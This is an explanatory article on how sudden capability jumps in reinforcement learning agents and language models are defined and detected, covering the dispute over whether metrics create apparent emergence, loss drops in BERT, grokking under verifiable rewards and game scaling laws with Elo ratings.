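# Detecting sudden capability jumps in reinforcement learning agents

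## Reinforcement learning and four meanings of a jump

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that its later actions earn more. Researchers have used the method to train agents that play board games and video games, control robots and, more recently, answer questions in natural language. Progress is often uneven. Some agents stay poor at a task for most of their training and then improve within a small fraction of it. Others fail with a neural network of one size and succeed with the next size up. A steep rise or fall between neighbouring measurements is a jump, whatever its cause. "Emergence" is a stronger claim, which many jumps do not support. In research on language models, it usually means that an ability is absent at smaller scale, present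 at larger scale, and not predictable by extrapolation.

### An agent in a maze

A small maze with one entrance and one goal square is a simple example of an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, perhaps only the squares directly ahead, and makes one of four moves. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An episode is one attempt at the maze, which starts at the entrance and ends when the agent reaches the goal or the time limit. In this example, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else.

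The return is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ after 15 steps and only 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours short routes. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own. If the shortest route takes 15 steps, the best return is 0.86. An agent that follows this route in half of its episodes and never reaches the reward in the others has an expected return of 0.43 and a regret of 0.43.

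The maze has a sparse reward, since nearly every move earns nothing. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such environments are often difficult because the agent often receives a negligible signal. Suppose episodes end after 15 moves and only one 15-move route leads to the goal. An untrained agent that picks among four moves at random will succeed about once in $4^{15}$ episodes, or roughly once in a billion. Until then, every return is zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The first success makes the moves along that route slightly more likely, which makes further successes more likely. We should therefore expect roughly a long plateau (a stretch in which performance barely changes) followed by a quick climb.

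A training step is one update of the parameters, while an environment step is a single move in the maze. At intervals, researchers save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and test it on fresh episodes. A learning curve plots these test scores against training time. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial parameters and the exploratory moves. Two runs that differ only in their seeds may first reach the goal at quite different times.

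### Four horizontal axes

Training time is only one possible horizontal axis. A researcher can also train separate agents with different network sizes or amounts of compute and plot each agent's final score. The axis can be the number of training tasks, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 mazes, with agents always tested on mazes they have never seen. It can also be calendar time, with each point showing the best published system at that date. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* used calendar time and measured abrupt progress by how many years earlier it arrived than extrapolation predicted. It counted a jump equal to 10 to 100 years of earlier progress as a moderate discontinuity. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) defines a capability as emergent only with respect to a particular growing quantity, so the definition depends on the choice of axis.

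A jump on one axis need not appear on another. Suppose a small, a medium and a large network all learn the maze abruptly, after 4 million, 2 million and 1 million steps respectively. If the researchers stop every run at 3 million steps, only the small network fails, so a plot of success against size has a jump. If they stop at 5 million, all three succeed and the plot is flat. Something like this happens in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), larger models show an ability more often because they learn the internal patterns behind it faster on average.

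The causes can also differ from axis to axis. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, treated each skill as a separate mathematical function and derived S-shaped curves for new skills along training time, data and model size. They tested the model on a supervised problem without an agent, but the logic is general. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) explains these curves. Over training time, the S-shape comes from the dynamics of learning, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Over data, the model learns a skill only if the training set contains at least one example of it. Over size, the model has room for only the $N$ most frequent skills, so it learns the $k$-th most frequent skill only if $N \geq k$. A model with $N = k - 1$ will never acquire that skill, however long it trains, and its learning curve would not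 show that one more unit of capacity is enough.

Calendar time is the least controlled of the four, because successive teams change several things at once. Even if scores rise smoothly with compute, published scores will jump when one laboratory uses a hundred times more compute than its predecessor.

### Four claims behind one word

*Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) identifies at least four uses of "emergent" in work on language models. One refers to a property that nobody trained for, and another, nearly the opposite, to a property learned from the training data. *Emergence* (2025), which covers physics, biology, sociology and computer science, treats novelty as the defining characteristic and discusses twelve more that other writers sometimes add. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the formal wording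 of the best-known definition for language models includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both were important to its authors' claims. For agents, it helps to distinguish four claims.

A change is *steep* if the score moves much more between two neighbouring measurements than it does elsewhere in the series. This is the easiest claim to check, but it depends on how far apart the measurements are. Rogers and Luccioni point out that language models came in only a few sizes, such as 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters, and they expect that models in between would have shown a smooth transition. Steepness also depends on the choice of score. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a pass/fail threshold can make smooth progress look like a jump.

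A change is *unpredicted* if it falls outside the range forecast from earlier points, so whether it counts depends on the forecasting method and the margin of error. A steep change can still be predictable, as when water boils abruptly at a known temperature, and a gradual change can be unpredicted if the curve slowly bends away from its forecast until it is far outside the margin. It also matters when the forecast was made. CSET notes that researchers devised smoother scores for some language-model abilities only after seeing the jumps, which leaves open whether such scores would have predicted the jumps.

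A change is *new in kind* if the agent's behaviour becomes different, rather than the agent doing more of what it did before. For example, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese lay in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Early in training the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed deterministically for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply between these stages, so the changes were steep as well as new in kind. They were partly predicted, though, because the team's theory had implied that simple policies with high regret should give way to complex ones with low regret.

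A change can be novel without being sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the complexity-science definition of emergence, in which a system acquires a new organisation and with it a simpler description that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water without tracking its molecules. On this view, an agent that slowly came to rely on an internal map of the maze would be a better candidate for emergence than one whose score suddenly doubled.

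### Discontinuity in the strict sense

The strongest claim is that the change is *discontinuous*, meaning that it stays abrupt at any resolution and gets sharper as the system grows. The model for this is the phase transition in physics, which physicists track with an order parameter, a measured quantity that is near zero in one regime and large in the other. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why no finite system can have a phase transition in the strict sense. The quantities that describe the system derive from a sum of exponentials, one for each arrangement of its parts, and such a sum can fail to be smooth only if it has infinitely many terms. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, gives the example of a bucket of water left outside in winter. Because it holds a finite number of molecules, some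 $10^{25}$, its free energy is a smooth function of temperature, but the change near 0 °C is so sharp that it can be treated as discontinuous in practice.

What one can observe in finite systems is sharpening. Kadanoff describes how the magnetisation of a small model magnet passes slowly through zero as the external field reverses, and how the passage steepens as the magnet gains sites. A toy formula shows the pattern:

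$$s_N(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-N(x - x_c)}}$$

The score $s_N$ rises from 10% to 90% over a width of $2\ln 9 / N$, or about $4.4/N$. The width is 0.44 for $N = 10$ and 0.0044 for $N = 1{,}000$, and it stays above zero for every finite $N$.

The formula contains two quantities, the setting $x$ that the experimenter varies and the size $N$ of the system. A plot of an agent's score against network size has only one, because size is already on the horizontal axis. A test for sharpening would need, for example, learning curves at several network sizes, to see whether the climb narrows as the network gets larger. Much writing on neural networks uses "phase transition" without any such test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explicitly apply the term to qualitative shifts in general and do not assume discontinuity.

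Finitely many measurements cannot settle whether a jump is discontinuous. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, and a narrow enough S-curve can always fit between two neighbouring measurements. Measuring more finely only reduces the maximum possible width of the climb, and in training the finest possible interval is a single update. A parallel to Kadanoff's argument applies in the setting of Elliott and colleagues, where the expected return is a finite sum over possible episodes. Each term varies smoothly with the parameters, so the sum does too. (An agent that always takes its most probable move is different, since a minute change in the parameters can alter which move that is.) A serious case for discontinuity therefore needs measurements showing that the jump sharpens as size increases, plus a theory of what happens in the limit.

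### One invented learning curve

Suppose a single run of the maze agent, with one seed, gives these results on 100 test episodes per checkpoint:

| Training steps (millions) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reach the goal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 84 | 91 | 93 |

The curve is steep between 4 and 5 million steps, where the success rate rises by 81 percentage points. It rises by at most 7 points between any other two neighbouring measurements. The standard error of the 81-point rise is about 4 points, so luck in the test episodes does not explain it.

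It is also unpredicted, in a limited sense. Extending a straight line through the first five points gives 3% at 5 million steps, but the agent scored 84%. However, a researcher who had already watched ten other seeds jump between 3 and 7 million steps would not have been surprised.

The table doesn't show whether the behaviour is new in kind. The agent may have wandered at random until 4 million steps and then learned to navigate, or it may already have been getting within one square of the goal in most episodes and only had to learn the last turn. Both histories could produce the same numbers, so we would have to look at the agent's routes to tell them apart.

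The curve is not evidence of a discontinuity, because checkpoints every 10,000 steps might well show the rate passing through 10%, 30% and 60%. The table shows only that most of the climb took no more than a million steps. It also covers only one network and one maze, so it doesn't show whether larger networks would climb more sharply or whether smaller ones would fail.

Unpredictedness matters most for forecasting, because a team can prepare for a steep change if it knows roughly where the change will come. Extrapolation assumes that later points continue the pattern of earlier ones, but the first five entries in the table fit a climb at 5 million steps, a climb at 50 million, or no climb at all, and fitting a different curve will not show which is right. The same problem arises when the flat scores come from small networks instead of early checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that,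 for hazardous abilities, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model, and trends fitted to small models offer limited insight into large ones. CSET worries that a dangerous ability that appears without warning may leave too little time for countermeasures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even developers often find it difficult to predict how general-purpose models acquire new capabilities. If small systems give no sign of a jump, a useful warning would have to come from something other than extrapolating their scores, such as runs with other seeds or a measurement that changes while the success rate is still at 3%.

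## Language models and the dispute over metrics

For language models, researchers can measure cross-entropy loss, which changes even while the success rate on a task stays flat. A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. Cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text, and it usually falls smoothly as models grow. Scores on particular tasks sometimes stay flat and then rise sharply. The dispute over emergence is largely about whether the loss or the task scores better reflect how a model's capabilities develop.

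### The claim of 2022

The usual definition of emergence in language models comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The paper treats the ability's unpredictability as a consequence of its absence in smaller models. On a plot, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above chance. The paper also calls this a phase transition, using the term loosely.

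One of their examples is arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests in which OpenAI gave GPT-3 models of several sizes a few worked examples, followed by 2,000 problems of each type, and counted only exactly correct answers. The model with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the one with 175 billion solved 80.2%. Wei and colleagues nevertheless place the start of the ability at the 13-billion model, where scores first rise above zero, so even locating a jump takes some judgement. Another example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully. DeepMind's Gopher models with up to 7.1 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the 280-billion model scored more than 20% above it. There was no Gopher model between these sizes, so this jump spans a 40-fold increase in parameters.

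The models behind these results date from 2020 to 2022, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Even at the time, the thresholds were shifting. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion parameters and no major change to either. A smaller PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, had not. The threshold for an ability therefore depends on the model family and how it was trained.

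### Ten steps in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Many tasks require several steps to go right in a row. If each of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^k$. For $k = 10$:

| Success per step, $p$ | Average number of failed steps | Success on the whole task, $p^{10}$ |
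|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The steps may be tokens in an answer or rooms in a maze. When $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the agent gets much better at individual rooms, but a researcher who runs 100 test episodes will probably see no successes at 0.50 and about three at 0.70. When $p$ rises by about the same amount, from 0.80 to 0.99, the success rate goes from 11% to 90%.

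Schaeffer and colleagues put this in terms of model size. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. The probability of a correct token is then

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

and the accuracy on an answer of $L$ tokens is roughly $p(N)^L$. Nothing in the model family changes abruptly, but accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Now take the same answers and count wrong tokens instead. The expected number is about $L(1 - p(N))$, which falls gradually. Two further problems can make the jump look sharper. With too few test questions, a small success rate is indistinguishable from zero, and with too few large models, there are no points along the climb.

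The independence assumption is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a single misunderstanding spoils all ten steps, a model with $p = 0.80$ could succeed on the whole task 80% of the time, because its errors would not compound. More importantly, the arithmetic shows only that a smooth $p$ *can* produce a jump. Measurements are needed to establish whether $p$ was smooth in the published cases.

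### Scoring the same answers again

Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement with size became steady. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer. The geometric fall is the more telling result because it is specifically predicted by $p^L$, the chance of getting all $L$ tokens right if each is independently right with probability $p$, whereas any jump could be expected to look gentler on a gentler scale.

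The second test drew on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues flagged curves whose overall change was large compared with the typical step between neighbouring models, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases in a list that Wei had labelled by hand: exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which awards 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. The jumps disappeared in a cleaner comparison, which kept LaMDA and its tasks fixed but replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. For a two-way choice, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option.

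Selection can also produce apparent jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, and a few of these will look like jumps by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in vision networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of it. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the curve jumped. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but the gain looked sudden when a whole sequence had to be right. Scoring alone can therefore produce an apparent jump, but this doesn't establish that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The researchers say that language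 models may still have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation a year earlier and judged it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss improved with size even while its accuracy stayed near chance, which fits the explanation well. But performance on three text-generation tasks jumped under every available metric, including some that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer, which is that scores on partial-credit metrics can also rise sharply. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four tokens and takes a root, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero, however many of its tokens are right.

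The multiple-choice tasks are harder to explain by the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as LaMDA grew, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose. A continuous score can therefore remove the jump without making the ability predictable. A forecaster who tracked only the log-probability of the right option would have seen smooth progress but would not have known when the separation would come.

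### Breaks in the loss itself

The loss itself sometimes changes suddenly, so scoring can't explain every sudden change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. As the drop began, some attention heads, the components that weight other words in the sentence, quickly began to focus on grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve on a test that pairs acceptable sentences with ungrammatical ones.

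The team then added a penalty during training that discouraged the attention pattern, and the later gain in complex grammar did not appear. This makes it much more likely that the internal change was a cause of the improvement. The breaks also remained when the team used other continuous measures, and when it plotted the results against the size of the network's weights instead of training steps.

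However, Chen and colleagues studied training time at one network size, while Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about model size. Both can be right, because an abrupt change during training need not appear in a plot of final losses against size. The BERT result rules out the broader idea that abrupt change in a language model is always a product of pass/fail scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion, reporting simultaneous breaks during training in several continuous measures of a model's text, such as word length and vocabulary. But these measures all describe the output of the same model, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate experiments would be.

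*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (ICLR 2025) goes further and proposes why a break should occur at a particular point. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language with a known grammar and rules about which properties each object can have. Once a network had learned these general structures, its performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

Percolation theory describes how scattered links join into a connected whole. Objects can be drawn as dots on the left and properties as dots on the right, with a line for every pair that has occurred in training. With few lines, there are only small clusters. Once the number of lines passes a critical value, one large cluster forms and soon includes most of the dots, and a learner could then use the connections to infer pairs it has never seen. For $n$ objects and $m$ properties joined at random, the standard theory puts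 this critical value near $\sqrt{nm}$. For 100 objects and 400 properties, that is 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs, and it rises to 400 if there are 1,600 properties.

The percolation model predicted how the jump shifted when the researchers changed the structure of the data. I think this is better evidence than another steep curve, because the prediction could have failed. In the graph, the transition also sharpens as the number of dots grows, as a phase transition in the strict sense requires. But the researchers wrote the rules of this language themselves, and nobody has a comparable list of objects and properties for ordinary text.

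### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, the choice of metric seems to explain some reported capability jumps but not all. Barez and colleagues reach this conclusion, noting that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

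Much of the recent work has a more practical aim, which is to forecast the performance of large models from small ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several attempts. One method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until one passes, so that a success rate of one in ten thousand can be measured instead of appearing as zero. A test bed called DataDecide compares 25 training corpora at 14 small scales. With likelihood-based metrics, five well-known benchmarks became over 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target compute. These predictions are about which corpus will produce the better model, which is easier to forecast than when a missing ability will appear. Other work in the same review finds that abilities correlate better with a model's loss than with its parameter count, and often appear once the loss falls below a threshold. In that case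 the jump remains, but loss gives forecasters a better variable to plot ability against.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that could count against either side of the dispute. Researchers would score the same models with the original pass/fail metric and a continuous one, fit the continuous curve using only models below the threshold, and predict the scale at which the pass/fail score should rise sharply. The metric explains the jump if the prediction succeeds, but not if the continuous score itself departs abruptly from the fitted curve. The result would still depend heavily on which continuous score is used, as LaMDA's right and wrong options show.

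### Smooth averages in reinforcement learning

Training a language model with reinforcement learning makes it much more like the maze agent. The model is the policy, each written answer is an episode, and a program checks the answer and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

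To see whether such training is predictable, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour on one graphics processor. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R$ as a function of training compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half of the gain has occurred, and $B$ the steepness. One fit for their preferred recipe gave $B$ close to 2. With $B = 2$, a tenth of the gain has occurred at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and nine tenths at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Going from a tenth to nine tenths of the gain therefore takes a ninefold increase in compute, so the rise is fairly gradual.

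The curve also predicted later training progress well. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 answers each. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the run's progress up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling. These forecasts assume a fixed recipe. In one comparison, a change in numerical precision alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

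There are two reasons not to read this as evidence against jumps. Khatri and colleagues exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because their fits are more stable without them, but that is where one would most expect a plateau followed by a take-off. The S-shape is also less certain than the good forecasts suggest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and finds that both fit with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning.

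The other reason is averaging. Suppose each of the 1,000 test problems switched from never solved to always solved, at times spread over the run. The average pass rate would still rise smoothly. To see these jumps, one has to separate the hard problems from the rest.

### Long plateaus and rapid success

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, did this with families of programming puzzles. In one family, which has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles, the model writes programs in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The starting model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. This is strong evidence that it could not solve them, though 12,800 failures are still compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%.

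Training made no progress when the reward required a program to pass every test case. When the reward was the fraction of test cases passed, it rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with complete solutions below 0.01%. The team then tried warming up on partial credit before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then it climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5%, which would look like zero on the plot, would have supplied about four successes per step to learn from.

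The same team saw a second jump when they trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The pass rate was near zero until about step 200 and then rose to 0.7. Afterwards the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined its trained skills in new ways, up from almost none, but it still failed at kinds of motion that needed a different approach. Sun and colleagues call these changes grokking, a term first used for networks that memorise their training data and only much later generalise. Here the reward before the jump was near zero even on the training problems, so the resemblance is mainly in the shape of the curve. They also use the term phase transition, again in the loose sense.

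Passing every test case is the kind of all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about, but in reinforcement learning the score can also be the reward, and then it affects what the agent learns. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each succeeding with probability $p$, and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them succeed. The expected reward is $p^{10}$, and its slope is $10p^9$, which is about 0.02 at $p = 0.5$ and 3.9 at $p = 0.9$. The same small improvement in $p$ therefore raises the expected reward about 200 times as much at 0.9 as at 0.5, so we should expect $p$ to improve slowly at first and then speed up. A researcher who re-scored the run with a continuous measure might still find a jump. It would reflect a real change in the agent's ability, but a reward with partial credit might have prevented it.

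*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) develops a theory of the whole course of training that explains both the plateau and the transition after it. But some plateaus do not end. In Sun and colleagues' work, training produced no complete solutions to a harder family of puzzles, even with partial credit. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can keep earning positive rewards on some training examples without ever improving on them. On other examples that were difficult at first, the model improved smoothly.

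### What game agents lack

The argument over language models could make progress because both sides could use the cross-entropy loss. This loss is continuous, training directly minimises it, and the text supplies the correct token at every position. Researchers can also give the model the correct earlier tokens when measuring its prediction of the next one, so a mistake at the third token does not stop them from measuring the fourth.

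If an agent gets stuck in the third room of a ten-room maze, the attempt provides no information about its skill in the fourth. Researchers could instead count the rooms it clears, which average 3.6, 5.9 and 9.5 for per-room success probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99. This average rises less sharply than the rate of clearing the whole maze, but it still compounds the per-room probabilities. To measure each room separately, a researcher would have to start the agent at the entrance to each one. Training losses for game agents often measure something like the error in the agent's predictions of future reward, which can grow when the agent reaches unfamiliar rooms, even though it is playing better.

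Reinforcement learning agents also lack a fixed body of data. Researchers can test every language model in a family on the same held-out text, but an agent collects its own data and reaches new situations as its policy improves. A bend in its learning curve may therefore come from a change in how it learns or from its arrival in an easier part of its environment. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are in between. Khatri and colleagues, for example, could keep their 1,000 test problems fixed while the model wrote the answers it learned from. In a competitive game, even the difficulty of the task depends on the opponent.

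## Scaling laws in games and the choice of score

When an agent plays alone, the usual score is its average return. But game designers decide how many points each event is worth, and those points need not rise evenly with skill. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20. Presumably an agent that survives most of a level is close to surviving all of it, which earns it both the points for the last enemies and the bonus. The learning curve can therefore steepen without any sudden gain in skill.

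Designers also adjust the points to steer their agents. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a survival game with nine floors and 65 achievements, such as collecting materials or defeating a particular enemy. In early experiments, every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died quickly there. The team then made achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points according to difficulty. An agent with ten of the easiest achievements and two of the hardest would score 12 points under the first scheme and 26 under the second.

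A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to scale and lets researchers forecast large training runs from small ones. Such a law is harder to find if the scoring method itself causes bends in the performance curve, because the formula then has to describe the scoring as well as the agent.

### Compute as the score

Hilton and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, got around the problem by using compute itself as the score. They trained networks of many sizes in the same way and called the collection a model family. The *intrinsic performance* of an agent is the least training compute with which any member of the family, whatever its size, reaches the same return, averaged over seeds. Some invented numbers show how this works:

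| Training compute | Best return at that compute | Intrinsic performance of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 220 | 20 | 220 |
| 400 | 22 | 400 |

The best return doubles from 10 to 20 between 200 and 220 units of compute. Intrinsic performance rises by only a tenth, because training an agent that scores 20 takes a tenth more compute than training one that scores 10.

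The first and last columns are identical, as they would be for any returns that kept rising. Changing the 20 and the 22 to 2,000 and 2,200, for example, would leave the last column the same. Intrinsic performance by definition maps the best result at each compute budget onto a straight line, so it can't be used to detect a jump along that line.

That was never its purpose. With the bends of the frontier out of the way, Hilton and colleagues could ask how network size and experience trade off against each other. They found that intrinsic performance $I$ approximately follows

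$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{b}{E^{\alpha_E}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment (the environment steps of the maze example), and the other symbols are positive constants. Each term on the right is a bottleneck. With unlimited experience the second term vanishes and $I$ grows as a power of $N$, while with an unlimited network $I$ grows as a power of $E$. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times E$, so the formula also gives the best network size for a compute budget $C$:

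$$N \propto C^{\,1/(1 + \alpha_N/\alpha_E)}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the best network size grows as the square root of compute, so with 100 times the compute, the best network is 10 times larger and trains on 10 times as much experience. The measured exponent relating network size to compute was between about 0.40 and 0.65 in one group of games and about 0.76 in another. The researchers don't trust the precise values, partly because they did not tune a separate run for each compute budget.

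The experiments covered three kinds of environment. The first was the Procgen Benchmark, a set of games with procedurally generated levels. The team used easy and hard versions of three of them, CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot. The second was a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. The third was a toy task in which the agent labels handwritten digits and gets a reward for each correct label. The team ran three seeds for each Procgen setting, one for Dota 2, and 20 for the digits, where they averaged the middle 16. Three seeds are enough to draw an average curve, but too few to tell much about how often a run gets stuck or starts improving late.

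The power law would still fail if networks of one size learned abruptly at a budget where the best networks were improving gradually, because their intrinsic performance would rise sharply and depart from the fitted curve. The law fitted the learning curves closely in all three kinds of environment, which is some evidence against jumps limited to one network size. But Hilton and colleagues weakened this evidence by smoothing each curve until it mostly rose and by excluding the start of training. In Procgen they dropped the first 3 million of 200 million interactions, and in Dota 2 the first 2 billion of between 13.6 and 82.6 billion, so the fit would not show a jump during those periods.

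Intrinsic performance is also very sensitive to measurement error where return barely rises with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the best return only from 3.0 to 3.1, an error of 0.1 in the measured return changes an agent's intrinsic performance by a factor of ten. Researchers also cannot use the measure to predict the return of an untrained agent. They can calculate that a run ten times larger will have ten times the intrinsic performance, but they have to train the agent to find out what return that corresponds to.

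For this reason Hilton and colleagues also looked for what they call natural performance metrics, which follow a simple law without having been defined to do so. They found one for CoinRun, where the agent either collects the coin at the end of the level or gets nothing. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. In easy mode, a tenfold increase in intrinsic performance divides the ratio by about 2.5. However, the fit excludes data from early training with a ratio above 0.5, when the agent succeeded in fewer than two levels out of three. The power law therefore describes how a competent agent becomes more reliable, but not the rise from near-zero success to competence, where one would look for a jump.

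In Dota 2 the natural metric was TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses. It roughly followed the power law, except at the highest ratings. Ratings of this kind had already produced smooth curves in board games.

### Ratings from wins and losses

The best-known such rating is the Elo score, which comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A, with a draw counting as half a win, is

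$$P_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating leaves expected scores unchanged. The underlying Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a strength $\gamma$ and sets the expected score of A against B at $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$. Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale, $R = 400\log_{10}\gamma$. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength is a power law in compute.

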